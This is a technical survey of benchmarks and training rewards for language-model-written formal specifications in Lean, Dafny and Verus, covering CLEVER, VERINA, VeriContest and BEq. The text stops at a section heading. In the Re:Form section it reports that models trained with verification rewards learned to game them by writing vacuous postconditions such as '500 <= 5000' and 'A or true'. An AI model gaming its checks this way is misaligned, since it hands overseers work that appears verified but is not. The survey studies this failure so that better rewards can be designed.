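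Once a model has proved its specification equivalent to the reference, it makes no logical difference which one the program is proved against, because a program that meets either specification meets both. The choice matters when the model has no such proof, which in 2025 was the case for nearly all the problems. Claude 3.7 with a proof-search tool proved 14 programs correct, but for 13 of them it had not proved its own specification equivalent to the reference. Those 13 proofs would have been worth little if they had been against the model's own specifications, since those had not been shown to match the reference.

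### How long the references took

Annotators spent about 25 minutes on average writing each reference and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's work, or roughly 107 hours for 161 problems. Some of the more complex references took over an hour.

Thakur and colleagues wrote correctness proofs for a small random sample of the problems to check that they were feasible. The proofs ranged from 10 lines for problem 17 to 225 for problem 0. So for most of the benchmark, they had no proof that any program could meet the reference. One task is to find the nth prime Fibonacci number, which may not exist for every n, because whether there are infinitely many is an open question.

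A successful proof of equivalence also doesn't show that the reference is right. Problem 139 in the CLEVER appendix, the Brazilian factorial, asks for the product of all factorials from n! down to 1!. The reference states that the result for 0 is 1 and that for larger n, the result divided by n! equals the program's output for n − 1. However, Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers. For n = 2, the right answer is 2! × 1! = 2, but 3 also satisfies the reference because 3 / 2 rounds down to 1, the correct output for n = 1. A program that returns 3 for n = 2 and then multiplies by the next factorial each time would satisfy the reference but give wrong answers from n = 2 onwards.

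Claude 3.7 wrote a correct program for this problem and proved it correct in 35 lines, the longest correctness proof that any model found. But if it had written an exact specification in step 1, it could not have completed step 2, because the faulty program satisfies the reference and not the exact specification.

### The results in 2025

Thakur and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and DeepSeek-R1. Each model's prompts included one or two solved examples. In two further set-ups, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote their proofs through COPRA, an agent that prompts the model for one tactic at a time and returns Lean's error messages. The time limit was 600 seconds. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems out of 161.

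| Approach | Specifications that compiled | Specifications proved equivalent | Lines per equivalence proof | Programs proved correct | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 136 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 133 | 2 | 26–33 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 | 1 | 38 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 115 | 1 | 26 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 123 | 3 | 16–44 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 131 | 2 | 16–45 | 14 | 1 |

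Every approach that solved a problem end to end solved only problem 53. The 14 programs that Claude 3.7 proved with COPRA include every program that any other approach proved, so no approach had a verified program for the other 147 problems. Most programs compiled, which also required passing example tests adapted from HumanEval. Of o4-mini's programs, 134 compiled by this definition and 3 had a proof.

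Thakur and colleagues say the end-to-end score is low largely because problems with manageable equivalence proofs often have difficult correctness proofs, and vice versa. This mismatch can explain only a small part of the low score, because no approach certified more than three specifications, so none could have solved more than three problems even without it.

They also conclude that equivalence proofs are longer and harder to find than correctness proofs. The equivalence proofs averaged between 16 and 38 lines, depending on the approach, and the correctness proofs between 6 and 14. The equivalence proofs the authors wrote by hand for their example problems took 29 to 82 lines, so some proofs may have been too long for a model to finish in ten minutes.

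The timings are less clear. In four of the six approaches, successful equivalence proofs took less time on average than successful correctness proofs (87 seconds versus 204 for o4-mini). But these averages exclude failed attempts, and each approach had only one to three successful equivalence proofs.

Between 115 and 140 specifications compiled, but at most 3 were proved equivalent to the reference. A specification without a proof may differ from the reference, or it may be equivalent but the model ran out of time to prove it. The 2025 counts do not distinguish these cases, so they do not show how many of the specifications were wrong.

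In 2026, Sosso and colleagues reported that agents built on newer models met the same end-to-end criterion on up to 59 of the 161 problems. They allowed an hour or more for each attempt at a step.

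## Combining proofs with tests: the VERINA benchmark

CLEVER's scores do not distinguish a wrong specification from a correct one that nobody managed to prove equivalent. VERINA separates the two cases by using tests when no proof is found. Ye and colleagues released it in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Each of its 189 Lean tasks has a description, a reference program, a reference specification and a set of test cases. Ye and colleagues translated 108 of the tasks from collections of Dafny problems and took the other 81 from student submissions to a theorem-proving course. Some of the original descriptions were too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so they expanded them, and the median description now has 110 words.

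The model receives a problem's description and its input and output types. It writes a precondition and a postcondition as two Lean definitions, and VERINA's evaluator then checks each of the four implications between these and the reference definitions.

### From proofs to tests

For each implication, the evaluator goes through up to four steps.

1. A language model tries to write a Lean proof of the implication for all inputs and outputs. If Lean accepts the proof, the implication holds.
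2. If the model finds no proof, the evaluator checks the implication only on the task's test cases. Lean's `decide` computes whether a statement is true, provided that a finite calculation can settle it.
3. Some statements stay open even with the test values filled in, because the specification refers to further variables, as in "for every list s". Lean's `plausible` tactic then tries up to 1,000 random values for these variables and looks for a counterexample. This is property-based testing.
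4. The evaluator repeats the process for the negation of the implication. If only one of the two runs gives a definite result, that result counts.

The fourth step helps with claims that some value exists. A random search that finds no such value doesn't refute the claim, because the search may have missed it. But finding one value that fits refutes the negation, which shows that the original claim is true.

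The test cases have labels that simplify step 2. A positive test is a valid input with a correct output, and a negative test is either an invalid input or a valid input with a wrong output. Ye and colleagues checked that the reference specification accepts every positive test and rejects every negative one. The evaluator therefore already knows whether P and Q hold for each test and only has to check the generated specification.

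| Implication | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| P ⇒ P̂ | The generated precondition accepts every valid input |
| P̂ ⇒ P | The generated precondition rejects every invalid input |
| P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q | The generated postcondition rejects every wrong output |
| P ∧ Q ⇒ Q̂ | The generated postcondition accepts every correct output |

In the first row, for example, an invalid input makes P false, so only a valid input can refute the implication. After step 1, the reference specification matters only because it justifies the labels.

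The process ends in one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Lean accepted a proof | pass | pass |
| Might hold | The tests passed, but there is no proof | pass | pass |
| Unknown | Lean could not settle the tests | fail | pass |
| Does not hold | There is a counterexample | fail | fail |

A specification passes only if none of the four implications fails. Some verdicts are unknown, so a model's score is a range. The lower bound counts every unknown as a failure, and the upper bound counts every unknown as a pass. A specification that does not compile fails under both.

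One unknown result came from a task about the longest increasing subsequence of a list. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition that included a condition on every possible list of integers, and neither computation nor random sampling could settle it.

An evaluator that records such cases as failures can produce badly misleading results. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, ran VERINA's tests on specifications by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 469 results that their software did not record as passes, 357 carried error messages from the testing software, and the other 112 did not contain enough evidence to show a mistake in the specification. One task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. The generated specification required an output without duplicates, so it excluded the wrong output [2, 2, 5] for the input [5, 2, 2, 5]. But Lean found no procedure for computing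 whether the specification was true, and the software recorded the specification as accepting none of the 5 correct outputs and rejecting none of the 15 wrong ones.

### Removing an element from an array

Ye and colleagues illustrate the evaluator with a function that removes the element at position k from an array s of integers. This is the reference specification, slightly simplified:

```
def removeElement_pre (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop :=
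  k < s.size

def removeElement_post (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
    (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
  res.size = s.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → res[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
  (∀ i, i < res.size → i ≥ k → res[i]! = s[i + 1]!)
```

Positions start at 0, so k must be smaller than the size of the array. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with the elements before position k unchanged and those after it moved one position to the left.

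Suppose one model's bound on k is one too tight and another's is one too loose. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the three preconditions give the following results.

| Precondition | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `k < s.size` (reference) | accepts | accepts | rejects | |
| `k < s.size - 1` | accepts | **rejects** | rejects | P ⇒ P̂ does not hold |
| `k < s.size + 1` | accepts | accepts | **accepts** | P̂ ⇒ P does not hold |

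The tight bound fails the positive test with k = 4 because it rules out removing the last element, which should be allowed. The loose bound fails the negative test with k = 5 because it allows this input even though the array has no position 5.

For an array of a given length, each wrong bound differs from the reference at only one value of k, so a test with any other k misses the error. A test with k = 2 on the five-element array detects neither error. Another invalid input that Ye and colleagues use, k = 2 with the one-element array [1], also misses the loose bound, because 2 < 1 + 1 is false and so the faulty precondition rejects that input too.

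Combined with the reference postcondition, the loose bound makes the specification impossible to meet, even though it only requires the program to handle more inputs. For k = 5, the result would need four elements and would have to agree with the original at positions 0 to 4. The result would have no element at position 4, so Lean would substitute the default value 0, but the original has 5 there.

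A specification can have a perfect postcondition and a useless precondition, as with the one for ascending lists. Nair and colleagues wrote an extreme example by hand, whose postcondition passed every test but whose precondition accepted none of the required inputs. VERINA's check of P ⇒ P̂ would reject that precondition on the first valid input.

### How wrong outputs are made from correct ones

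Ye and colleagues made the negative tests by *mutation*, altering positive tests so that they violate the precondition or the postcondition. Each positive test yields at least three negative ones, unless the output is true or false, which leaves only one wrong answer. The median task has 5 positive and 12 negative tests.

For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The paper's example lists three mutated outputs, each breaking a different clause of the postcondition.

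| Wrong output | Clause it violates |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | The result is one element shorter than the original |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | The elements before position k are unchanged |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | The elements after position k have moved one position left |

A generated postcondition that omits any one of these clauses accepts the corresponding wrong output, so it fails the test. Mutation therefore works well for catching specifications that follow the reference but omit a clause.

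Testing works less well against a specification that is wrong in a different way. Suppose a model writes that the result must be the original array with one element deleted and the rest in the same order. This postcondition never mentions k, so a program that always deletes the first element satisfies it. Yet it accepts the correct output and rejects all three wrong ones, because the first has too few elements and the other two repeat a number that occurs only once in the original. The verdict from these tests alone would be "might hold".

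Adding one more test changes the result. Elsewhere in the paper, Ye and colleagues use the wrong output [1, 2, 3, 5], which results from deleting the element at position 3 instead of position 2. The faulty postcondition accepts this output, so P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q does not hold. The evaluator catches the error only if someone thought to include a test where the wrong element is deleted.

### How often a proof settled the matter

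To measure how much the proof step contributes, Ye and colleagues had o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 try to prove that specifications the two models had written were equivalent to the reference specifications. The proofs succeeded in both directions for between 1.6% and 3.7% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the specification and which tried the proof. In testing, 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications and 41.6% of Claude's passed.

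| Outcome for o4-mini's specifications | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Holds, by proof | 3.7% |
| Might hold, by concrete test cases | 38.7% |
| Might hold, by property-based testing | 5.7% |
| Does not hold | 21.3% |
| Unknown | 7.2% |
| Does not compile | 24.1% |

(The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Only about one in thirteen of the specifications that passed had a proof, so in practice the 2025 scores mostly reflect test results.

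To check whether the tests were reliable, Ye and colleagues compared them with the proofs and found that the tests agreed whenever a proof succeeded. They also inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof, and judged all 20 correct. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 14% of such specifications were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

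They also varied the number of random values in step 3. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 reduced the unknowns from 10.5% to 7.2%, and doubling it to 2,000 changed nothing. So 1,000 random values are enough to settle the statements that random values can settle. The task may still have too few test cases, because the random values fill in only the extra variables in a specification, and the inputs and outputs still come from the fixed list.

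Provers have improved since. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a specification and tests it before writing any program. They compared its specifications for 188 VERINA tasks with the references, using an AI prover called Aristotle and inspecting by hand the cases where it did not establish equivalence. They classed 150 (about 80%) as equivalent. This is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of under 4%, because the specifications had already passed the system's own tests and a review by a language model. But it suggests that many of the proofs missing in 2025 were possible and that the models of the time could not find them.

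Proof is still much slower. Feng and colleagues spent about 8 hours on the equivalence checks with Aristotle, while property-based tests of VERINA's own reference specifications took 9 minutes. (They judged 16 of those references faulty.)

The proofs did reveal errors that testing had missed. Three generated specifications wrongly restricted the output in edge cases, for instance by applying to it a limit that the task sets only on the input. The system's test cases all happened to satisfy these restrictions, so none could expose the errors.

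### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best model in the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that passed in both directions for 52.3% of the tasks and wrote correct programs for 72.6%.

| Check on o3's specifications | Pass | Does not hold | Unknown | Does not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P ⇒ P̂ | 88.7% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| P̂ ⇒ P | 82.0% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q | 60.2% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 23.1% |
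| P ∧ Q ⇒ Q̂ | 57.1% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 23.1% |

When o3's preconditions were wrong, they usually accepted inputs that the reference excludes. Its postconditions failed to compile (23.1%) far more often than the tests refuted them (about 2% in each direction). The 52.3% therefore reflects o3's command of Lean at least as much as its understanding of the tasks. Ye and colleagues also found that more capable models tend to write more complicated specifications, which leads to more unknowns. For 29.9% of Claude Opus 4.0's postconditions on the 81 tasks from student work, the evaluation could not determine whether they accept every correct output. About as many passed (29.6%).

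In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on the same tasks in May 2026, then repeated the evaluation with far more tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68.78% (130 of 189 tasks) on the original tests, well above the 52.3% that Ye and colleagues reported for o3, although o3's prompts each included two solved examples and GPT-5.5's included none.

The larger test suite, VERINAPLUS, draws on weaknesses in specifications that models write. Bai and colleagues had a model propose 40 inputs for each task, altered these to get many more, and used the reference precondition to sort them into valid and invalid inputs. The reference program supplied the correct outputs. To get wrong outputs, they had language models write specifications and then asked a stronger model for programs that meet a specification but solve the task incorrectly. They kept outputs that differed from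 the reference program's but satisfied the generated postcondition. Building the suite cost $58.89 in model fees.

| | VERINA | VERINAPLUS |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs with correct outputs, per task | 5.89 | 370.07 |
| Wrong outputs, per task | 12.69 | 1,114.01 |
| Invalid inputs, per task | 0.65 | 119.00 |
| GPT-5.5, specifications | 68.78% | 44.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, specifications (lower to upper bound) | 64.55–77.78% | 45.50–50.26% |

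GPT-5.5 fell from 130 tasks to 84, losing more than a third of its passes. Its score for programs fell much less, from 96.83% to 86.24%. The original tests already ran every line of the reference programs, so line coverage is a poor guide to how well a test suite detects weak specifications.

The original tasks have an average of 0.65 invalid inputs each, so at least a third have none, and the tests for those tasks cannot reject a precondition that is too loose. This is not a problem for tasks that accept every input, because no precondition can be too loose for them.

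The larger suite also narrowed the range for Claude Opus 4.7 from 13 percentage points to 5 and may have changed its rank. On the original tests, GPT-5.5's score is within the range for Opus 4.7, so the unknowns make it unclear which model is better. On the larger suite, the whole range for Opus 4.7 is above GPT-5.5's score.

Some of the drop may be spurious. Bai and colleagues count an output as wrong if it differs from the reference program's output, and they describe no further check against the reference postcondition. If a task allows several correct outputs, a correct specification that accepts all of them would fail this test. This affects only such tasks and seems unlikely to account for a drop of 46 tasks.

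### Compared with CLEVER

VERINA reaches a verdict on most specifications because it does not require a proof. In the 2025 evaluations, CLEVER left nearly every specification undecided, while VERINA passed about half of o3's and left a minority unknown. VERINA can also show that a specification is wrong, which a failed proof attempt cannot. A counterexample is conclusive as long as the test's label is right, and it identifies exactly which input or output the specification gets wrong.

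Ye and colleagues also argue that CLEVER has little practical value because it requires a correct reference specification, and a developer who already has one does not need another. But VERINA also needs a reference, both for its proofs and for the labels on its tests. Neither benchmark's evaluator would work as it stands for a developer without one, although labelled tests are usually easier to obtain than a complete formal specification.

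The two benchmarks also differ in which specifications a model may write. Because VERINA compares preconditions separately, a model that moves the bound on k into the postcondition fails on the invalid input k = 5, whereas CLEVER would accept its specification. Feng and colleagues compared specifications with VERINA's references and found 14 whose preconditions differed slightly, for instance by admitting more inputs. They considered all 14 valid. VERINA's format also rules out CLEVER's style of specification for the absolute value, which relates the program's outputs for x and −x, because a VERINA postcondition refers to only one input and its output.

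The main drawback of accepting tests is that a result of "might hold" does not support any conclusion about programs. If tests show only that a generated specification might be as strong as the reference, a valid proof that a program meets it may establish the wrong property, as with the program that always deletes the first element.

VERINA avoids this problem in its end-to-end task, where a model writes the program, the specification and the proof. As in CLEVER, the proof must show that the program meets the reference specification. The best model, o3, wrote both a correct program and a passing specification for 41.2% of the tasks. When the proof was also required, o3 and o4-mini did best, but they completed only 3.2% of the tasks.

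## Automatic implication checks and their use as training rewards

A benchmark compares each generated specification with its reference once, while reinforcement learning makes this kind of comparison hundreds of thousands of times. During training, a model produces several answers to each task, a program gives each answer a score, called the *reward*, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

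Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to write Dafny specifications for 4,500 programs. They sampled four answers per program and went through the whole set about 40 times, for about 720,000 answers in all. Training one of the models took roughly 20 hours. If comparing each answer with a reference specification took the ten minutes that CLEVER allowed for a proof, the comparisons would take nearly 14 years, run one after another. Models in the 2025 CLEVER evaluation also hardly ever found such a proof, and a model learns almost nothing from a reward that is almost always zero, because it rarely favours one answer over another.

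Training therefore needs a comparison that runs without a hand-written proof and succeeds reasonably often.

### The comparison as Dafny lemmas

A *lemma* in Dafny is a claim with a proof. Its `requires` lines are the assumptions, its `ensures` lines are the conclusion, and the body between the braces contains the proof steps. If the body is empty, the SMT solver has to prove the claim alone. A generated specification is at least as strong as the reference if two implications hold, and each implication becomes a lemma with an empty body. The following file compares the reference for the largest element of a list with the version that omits `m in xs`.

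```
predicate RefPre(xs: seq<nat>) { xs != [] }
predicate RefPost(xs: seq<nat>, m: nat) {
  m in xs && forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= m
}

predicate GenPre(xs: seq<nat>) { xs != [] }
predicate GenPost(xs: seq<nat>, m: nat) {
  forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= m
}

lemma CoversEveryInput(xs: seq<nat>)
  requires RefPre(xs)
  ensures GenPre(xs)
{}

lemma AdmitsNoWrongOutput(xs: seq<nat>, m: nat)
  requires RefPre(xs) && GenPost(xs, m)
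  ensures RefPost(xs, m)
{}
```

Because `xs` and `m` are parameters, the lemmas cover every list and output. Dafny proves `CoversEveryInput`, since the two preconditions are identical. It rejects `AdmitsNoWrongOutput`, which is false for the list [3, 1, 2] and the output 6. If the model adds the missing clause to `GenPost`, Dafny accepts both.

To check another answer, a script only has to replace the contents of `GenPre` and `GenPost`, but a rejected lemma may still be true. For example, the earlier rewording, which requires the smallest number m that no element exceeds, is equivalent to the reference. Proving that m is in the list requires considering m − 1. If m were missing, no element would exceed m − 1 either, so m would not be the smallest such number. A person would add this step to the body of the lemma. Without it, the solver may never try m − 1, and the script would then score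 a correct specification as wrong.

`ensures false` passes both lemmas, so a one-way check needs a third lemma for the feasibility condition:

```
lemma SomeOutputExists(xs: seq<nat>)
  requires GenPre(xs)
  ensures exists m: nat :: GenPost(xs, m)
{}
```

This lemma is often harder for a solver because the solver has to find an acceptable output. The script can skip the lemma if Dafny has already verified a program against the generated specification.

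The script also has to check the implication outside the program. Suppose it inserts the assertion `GenPost(xs, m) ==> RefPost(xs, m)` at the end of a correct method for finding the largest element. Dafny can then use any fact it can derive about the method, including that its result is in the list. If those facts prove `RefPost`, the assertion holds whatever `GenPost` contains, even `true`. The assertion covers only this program's outputs, whereas "at least as strong" is a claim about all programs.

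### Rewarding stronger specifications: Re:Form

In Re:Form, the model receives a Dafny program without annotations and returns the same program with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. It gets no plain-language description of the task, so the specification has to describe what the code does, even if the author intended something else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, Dafny verified them against the code, and people only spot-checked the results. Each reference is therefore true of its program but may leave out much of what the program does.

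Yan and colleagues first fine-tuned models of several sizes on 3,000 examples, then trained them further with up to three rewards.

- **Syntax reward.** The annotated program compiles.
- **Verification reward.** Dafny verifies the code against the generated specification.
- **Subset reward.** The generated specification is at least as strong as the reference. Dafny checks P ⇒ P̂ and P ⇒ (Q̂ ⇒ Q), which are the two implications in the lemmas above.

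The models were tested on 512 programs kept out of training. In the table, "verified" is the share of answers that Dafny verified, and "as strong" is the share at least as strong as the reference. Model size is in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Measure | Fine-tuning only | Syntax and verification rewards | Subset reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Verified | 33.6% | 92.8% | 65.8% |
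| 0.5 | As strong | 18.0% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| 3 | Verified | 48.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| 3 | As strong | 26.6% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 14 | Verified | 62.9% | 92.6% | 85.9% |
| 14 | As strong | 34.2% | 37.3% | 55.3% |

Without the subset reward, the smallest model's verified share almost tripled, while its share of specifications as strong as the reference rose by less than 3 percentage points. Yan and colleagues found that the models had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to verify and to add empty ones. One program for a game board had the postconditions `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`. Another postcondition had the form "A or true", which holds whatever A is.

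Adding the subset reward lowered the verified share at every size and raised the share of strong specifications by 9 to 19 percentage points. This is the clearest measured effect of using the comparison in training. However, the evaluation uses the same comparison as the reward, with references from the same model, so it shows that the training target improved but is not independent evidence that people would find the specifications better.

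Yan and colleagues also tested the largest model on 300 harder programs, which they made by combining several functions. It wrote specifications as strong as the reference for 7.7% of them (about 23 programs), compared with 4.7% (about 14) after fine-tuning alone. With counts this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

One of their examples raises doubts about the comparison itself. A program searches a square grid for a cell containing the letter p, which marks a princess. The reference requires that the grid contains a p and that the program returns the position of one. A model trained with the subset reward instead wrote two conditional postconditions:

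- If both coordinates of the result are −1, the grid contains no p.
- If neither coordinate is −1, the result is a position in the grid that contains a p.

Yan and colleagues call the generated specification strictly stronger than the reference because it also covers grids without a princess. But neither condition in its postcondition applies to the result (−1, 3), so it allows that result even when the grid contains a p, while the reference rules it out. As printed, the generated specification is therefore not at least as strong as the reference. Yan and colleagues insert their comparison into the input program before running Dafny, so the problem described above may explain why they classed the specification as stronger.

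### Training without the verification reward

Yan and colleagues trained one variant with only the syntax and subset rewards. It did not learn to write `ensures false`, although a reward for strength alone should encourage this. It wrote about as many strong specifications as the main model, and its verified share was somewhat lower but still higher than after fine-tuning alone. The model may have written contradictory postconditions too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. A longer run or a stronger optimiser might have produced them, so the result is only weak evidence that the verification reward is unnecessary.

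Yan and colleagues preferred this variant for exploration. For over 17% of programs, at least one of its 128 answers contained a new postcondition, compared with about 8% for the model also trained with the verification reward. They counted a postcondition as new if it ruled out outputs that all the fine-tuned model's postconditions together allowed. So a false postcondition also counts as new, because it rules out correct outputs. The higher figure may therefore partly reflect mistakes that the verification reward would have discouraged.

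### Comparing mathematical statements

Translating a theorem from English into Lean, known as *autoformalization*, raises the same problem as writing a specification. The translation may compile but state something else. A human-written Lean version can serve as the reference, but requiring a proof that each statement implies the other does not work here. *SemantEq* (2026), a paper on comparing formal statements, calls this test too loose. Any two true theorems imply each other, since each has a proof that does not need the other. By this test, "there are infinitely many primes" would be a correct translation of "2 + 2 = 4".

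Two theorem statements are logically equivalent whenever both are true or both are false, even if their meanings differ. Program specifications mostly avoid this problem because a specification is a condition that some programs meet and others do not. CLEVER's theorem requires two specifications to agree on every program.

Lean's *definitional equality* is too strict for comparing specifications. Two expressions are definitionally equal if unfolding definitions and computing turns one into the other. For a natural number n, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n but 0 + n is not, because of how Lean defines addition.

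In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) defined a test between these extremes called BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence). They argue that people regard two statements as equivalent when a short proof connects them, so BEq restricts which proofs it accepts.

1. Assume the first statement as an established theorem.
2. Have a language model write a proof of the second statement from it, using only eleven permitted tactics.
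3. Have Lean check the proof, and try again if it fails.
4. Repeat the process with the statements exchanged, and accept the pair only if both directions succeed.

One example is the theorem that every finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One Lean version states the condition as `Even (card G)`, and the other states that the number of elements leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. To derive the second version from the first, the proof uses `exact?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a fact that settles the goal, to show that remainder 0 implies evenness. The rest follows from the first version, which is assumed, so the proof doesn't have to establish anything about groups.

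### How far BEq agrees with people

Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs of statements that experts had labelled as equivalent or not. BEq classified 90.5% of the pairs correctly, and all 19 errors were equivalent pairs that it rejected. Every pair it accepted was equivalent (100% precision). The previous best method had a precision of 70.6% and an accuracy of 82.5%.

BEq missed many more equivalences in other tests. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, ran BEq on translations of problems from two collections. On miniF2F, which contains competition problems, BEq found 57 of the 122 equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted one other pair. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics, it found 8 of 49 and wrongly accepted none. BEq therefore rarely accepts a wrong pair, but it can miss most equivalent pairs when the mathematics is harder.

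*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss et al., 2024) introduces BEq+, a version of BEq that replaces the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies, so it gives the same result every time and runs without GPUs. On ProofNetVerif, the paper's set of 3,752 annotated examples, BEq+ identified 48.3% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 30.9% for a version of BEq that uses only `exact?`.

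*DRIFT* (2025), a system for translating theorems, uses BEq+ as its measure and cites a correlation of 0.974 with human judgement. BEq+ misses half the equivalent pairs, so it cannot match human judgement that closely on individual pairs, and the figure probably compares the overall scores of different systems. BEq+ could rank systems reliably if it misses a similar share of each system's correct translations. That would not make it reliable as a training reward, which depends on the verdict for each answer.

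False acceptances are still possible. According to *SemantEq*, a tactic that finishes a proof may prove the second statement from Lean's library without using the assumed one. BEq looks for the assumed theorem's name in the proof. BEq+ does this only for its first attempt and inserts the name in its other strategies, so the name's presence does not show that the proof needed the theorem. Poiroux and colleagues reported related false acceptances and have since made a fix the default. *SemantEq* instead inspects the proof term, which is the object Lean's kernel checks.

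### StepFun-Formalizer: BEq as a reward

In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used BEq to train a model. They took about 5,800 mathematical problems with reviewed Lean statements and gave the model a reward of 1 if BEq accepted its translation as equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. To save time, they allowed only `exact?` and limited each check to 60 seconds. The check also requires the proof to use the assumed statement.

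After 450 training steps, the average reward of the smaller of the two models had risen from 0.232 to 0.347, and its average score on three separate benchmarks had risen from 25.8% to 30.3%. The benchmark score is again the share of translations that BEq accepts, so part of the gain may come from writing statements in a form that `exact?` can handle. Results from the larger model suggest that the complete method is useful. It scored 40.5% on FormalMATH-Lite, where the best earlier model scored 35.1%, though that comparison includes the effects of two rounds of supervised training before the reinforcement learning.

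Wu and colleagues also had a separate prover attempt 10,000 translated problems. It proved 4,940 of the statements from their smaller model and 4,549 of those from the earlier model. This measure does not depend on BEq, but a translation that drops part of a theorem may be easier to prove than a faithful one, so the counts do not establish how many statements matched the original problems.

They also used BEq before training to choose among translations without a reference translation. An existing model generated 16 translations of each problem, and the researchers used BEq to sort them into groups of equivalent statements and kept one from the largest group. On FormalMATH-Lite, this raised the model's score from 35.1% to 45.9%.

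### Proofs for preconditions, tests for postconditions: VeriContest

Preconditions are easier to compare than postconditions, so the benchmark *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) treats them differently. It contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust that, like Dafny, relies on an SMT solver. A typical precondition in the benchmark only limits the length of a list and the size of its elements. The postcondition has to relate every possible input to its correct output, and Xie and colleagues judged that current language models could not reliably prove two postconditions equivalent.

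The check for preconditions covers both P ⇒ P̂ and P̂ ⇒ P. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes the Verus proofs and can repair a failed proof up to five times. If there is still no proof, human experts compare the two preconditions.

For postconditions, a tool called Post2Exe translates the generated postcondition into an ordinary program that returns true or false. The evaluation runs this program on an average of 246 correct outputs per problem, which it should accept, and 2,255 wrong ones, which it should reject. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's reference postconditions, and experts take over when it fails. It failed to translate 5% of the reference postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18% for hard ones.

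The tests also improved the references. One problem gives a sorted list and a target, and asks for the first and last positions of the target, or −1 twice if the target is absent. The original reference allowed positions below −1, so it accepted [−9, −8] as an answer. Post2Exe exposed 60 incomplete postconditions of this kind, and human review brought the total number of corrected specifications to 132, or 13% of the benchmark.

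GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 57.2% of the problems, the highest share among the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested. It wrote a correct program for 97.5%, but only 6.8% of its attempts at the complete task produced a program, a specification and a proof that all passed. The proof concerns the model's own specification, not the reference as in CLEVER and VERINA, so it may establish too little if the tests miss a weakness in that specification. Testing the program separately against the correct outputs reduces the risk that the program is wrong, but again relies on sampled inputs.

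Tests built from one correct output per input also need care when a task allows several correct outputs. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the evaluation leaves out 61 further problems in the benchmark's repository because checking their outputs requires a problem-specific judge.

This procedure would need changes to serve as a training reward, because experts cannot review thousands of answers an hour. A script could withhold the reward whenever the precondition proof or the translation by Post2Exe fails, but models would then go unrewarded for some correct specifications, mostly on hard problems.

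### One-way and two-way rewards

The following table shows which specifications each kind of reward would accept if the solver never failed. It assumes that the program always terminates and satisfies the reference, and that the reference constrains the program's output.

| Generated specification | Program verifies | At least as strong as the reference | Both of these | Equivalent to the reference |
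|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | yes | no | no | no |
| `requires false` | yes | no | no | no |
| `ensures false` | no | yes | no | no |
| Stricter than the reference, and true of the program | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Same meaning as the reference | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Weak specifications are easier to verify, and strong ones are more likely to pass the one-way comparison, so each check rejects extreme specifications that the other accepts. Adding the two rewards together would still reward `ensures true` for passing verification. Giving the verification reward only when the comparison also succeeds would prevent this, but fewer answers would receive any reward.

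An equivalence reward rejects `ensures false` without needing a program, but it also rejects specifications that improve on the reference. It would have been a poor choice for Re:Form, whose references came from a language model and could be incomplete. It makes more sense when the references are complete and written by humans, especially if the goal is to teach a model to read task descriptions, because a one-way reward also accepts specifications that add requirements the task description doesn't include.

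Equivalence also requires more successful proofs than the one-way comparison. If a solver proved each true implication 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would confirm both implications of the one-way comparison for 64% of correct specifications, and all four implications of equivalence for 41%.

### Missed equivalences and false acceptances

Both Re:Form and StepFun-Formalizer use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the others that the model gave to the same task:

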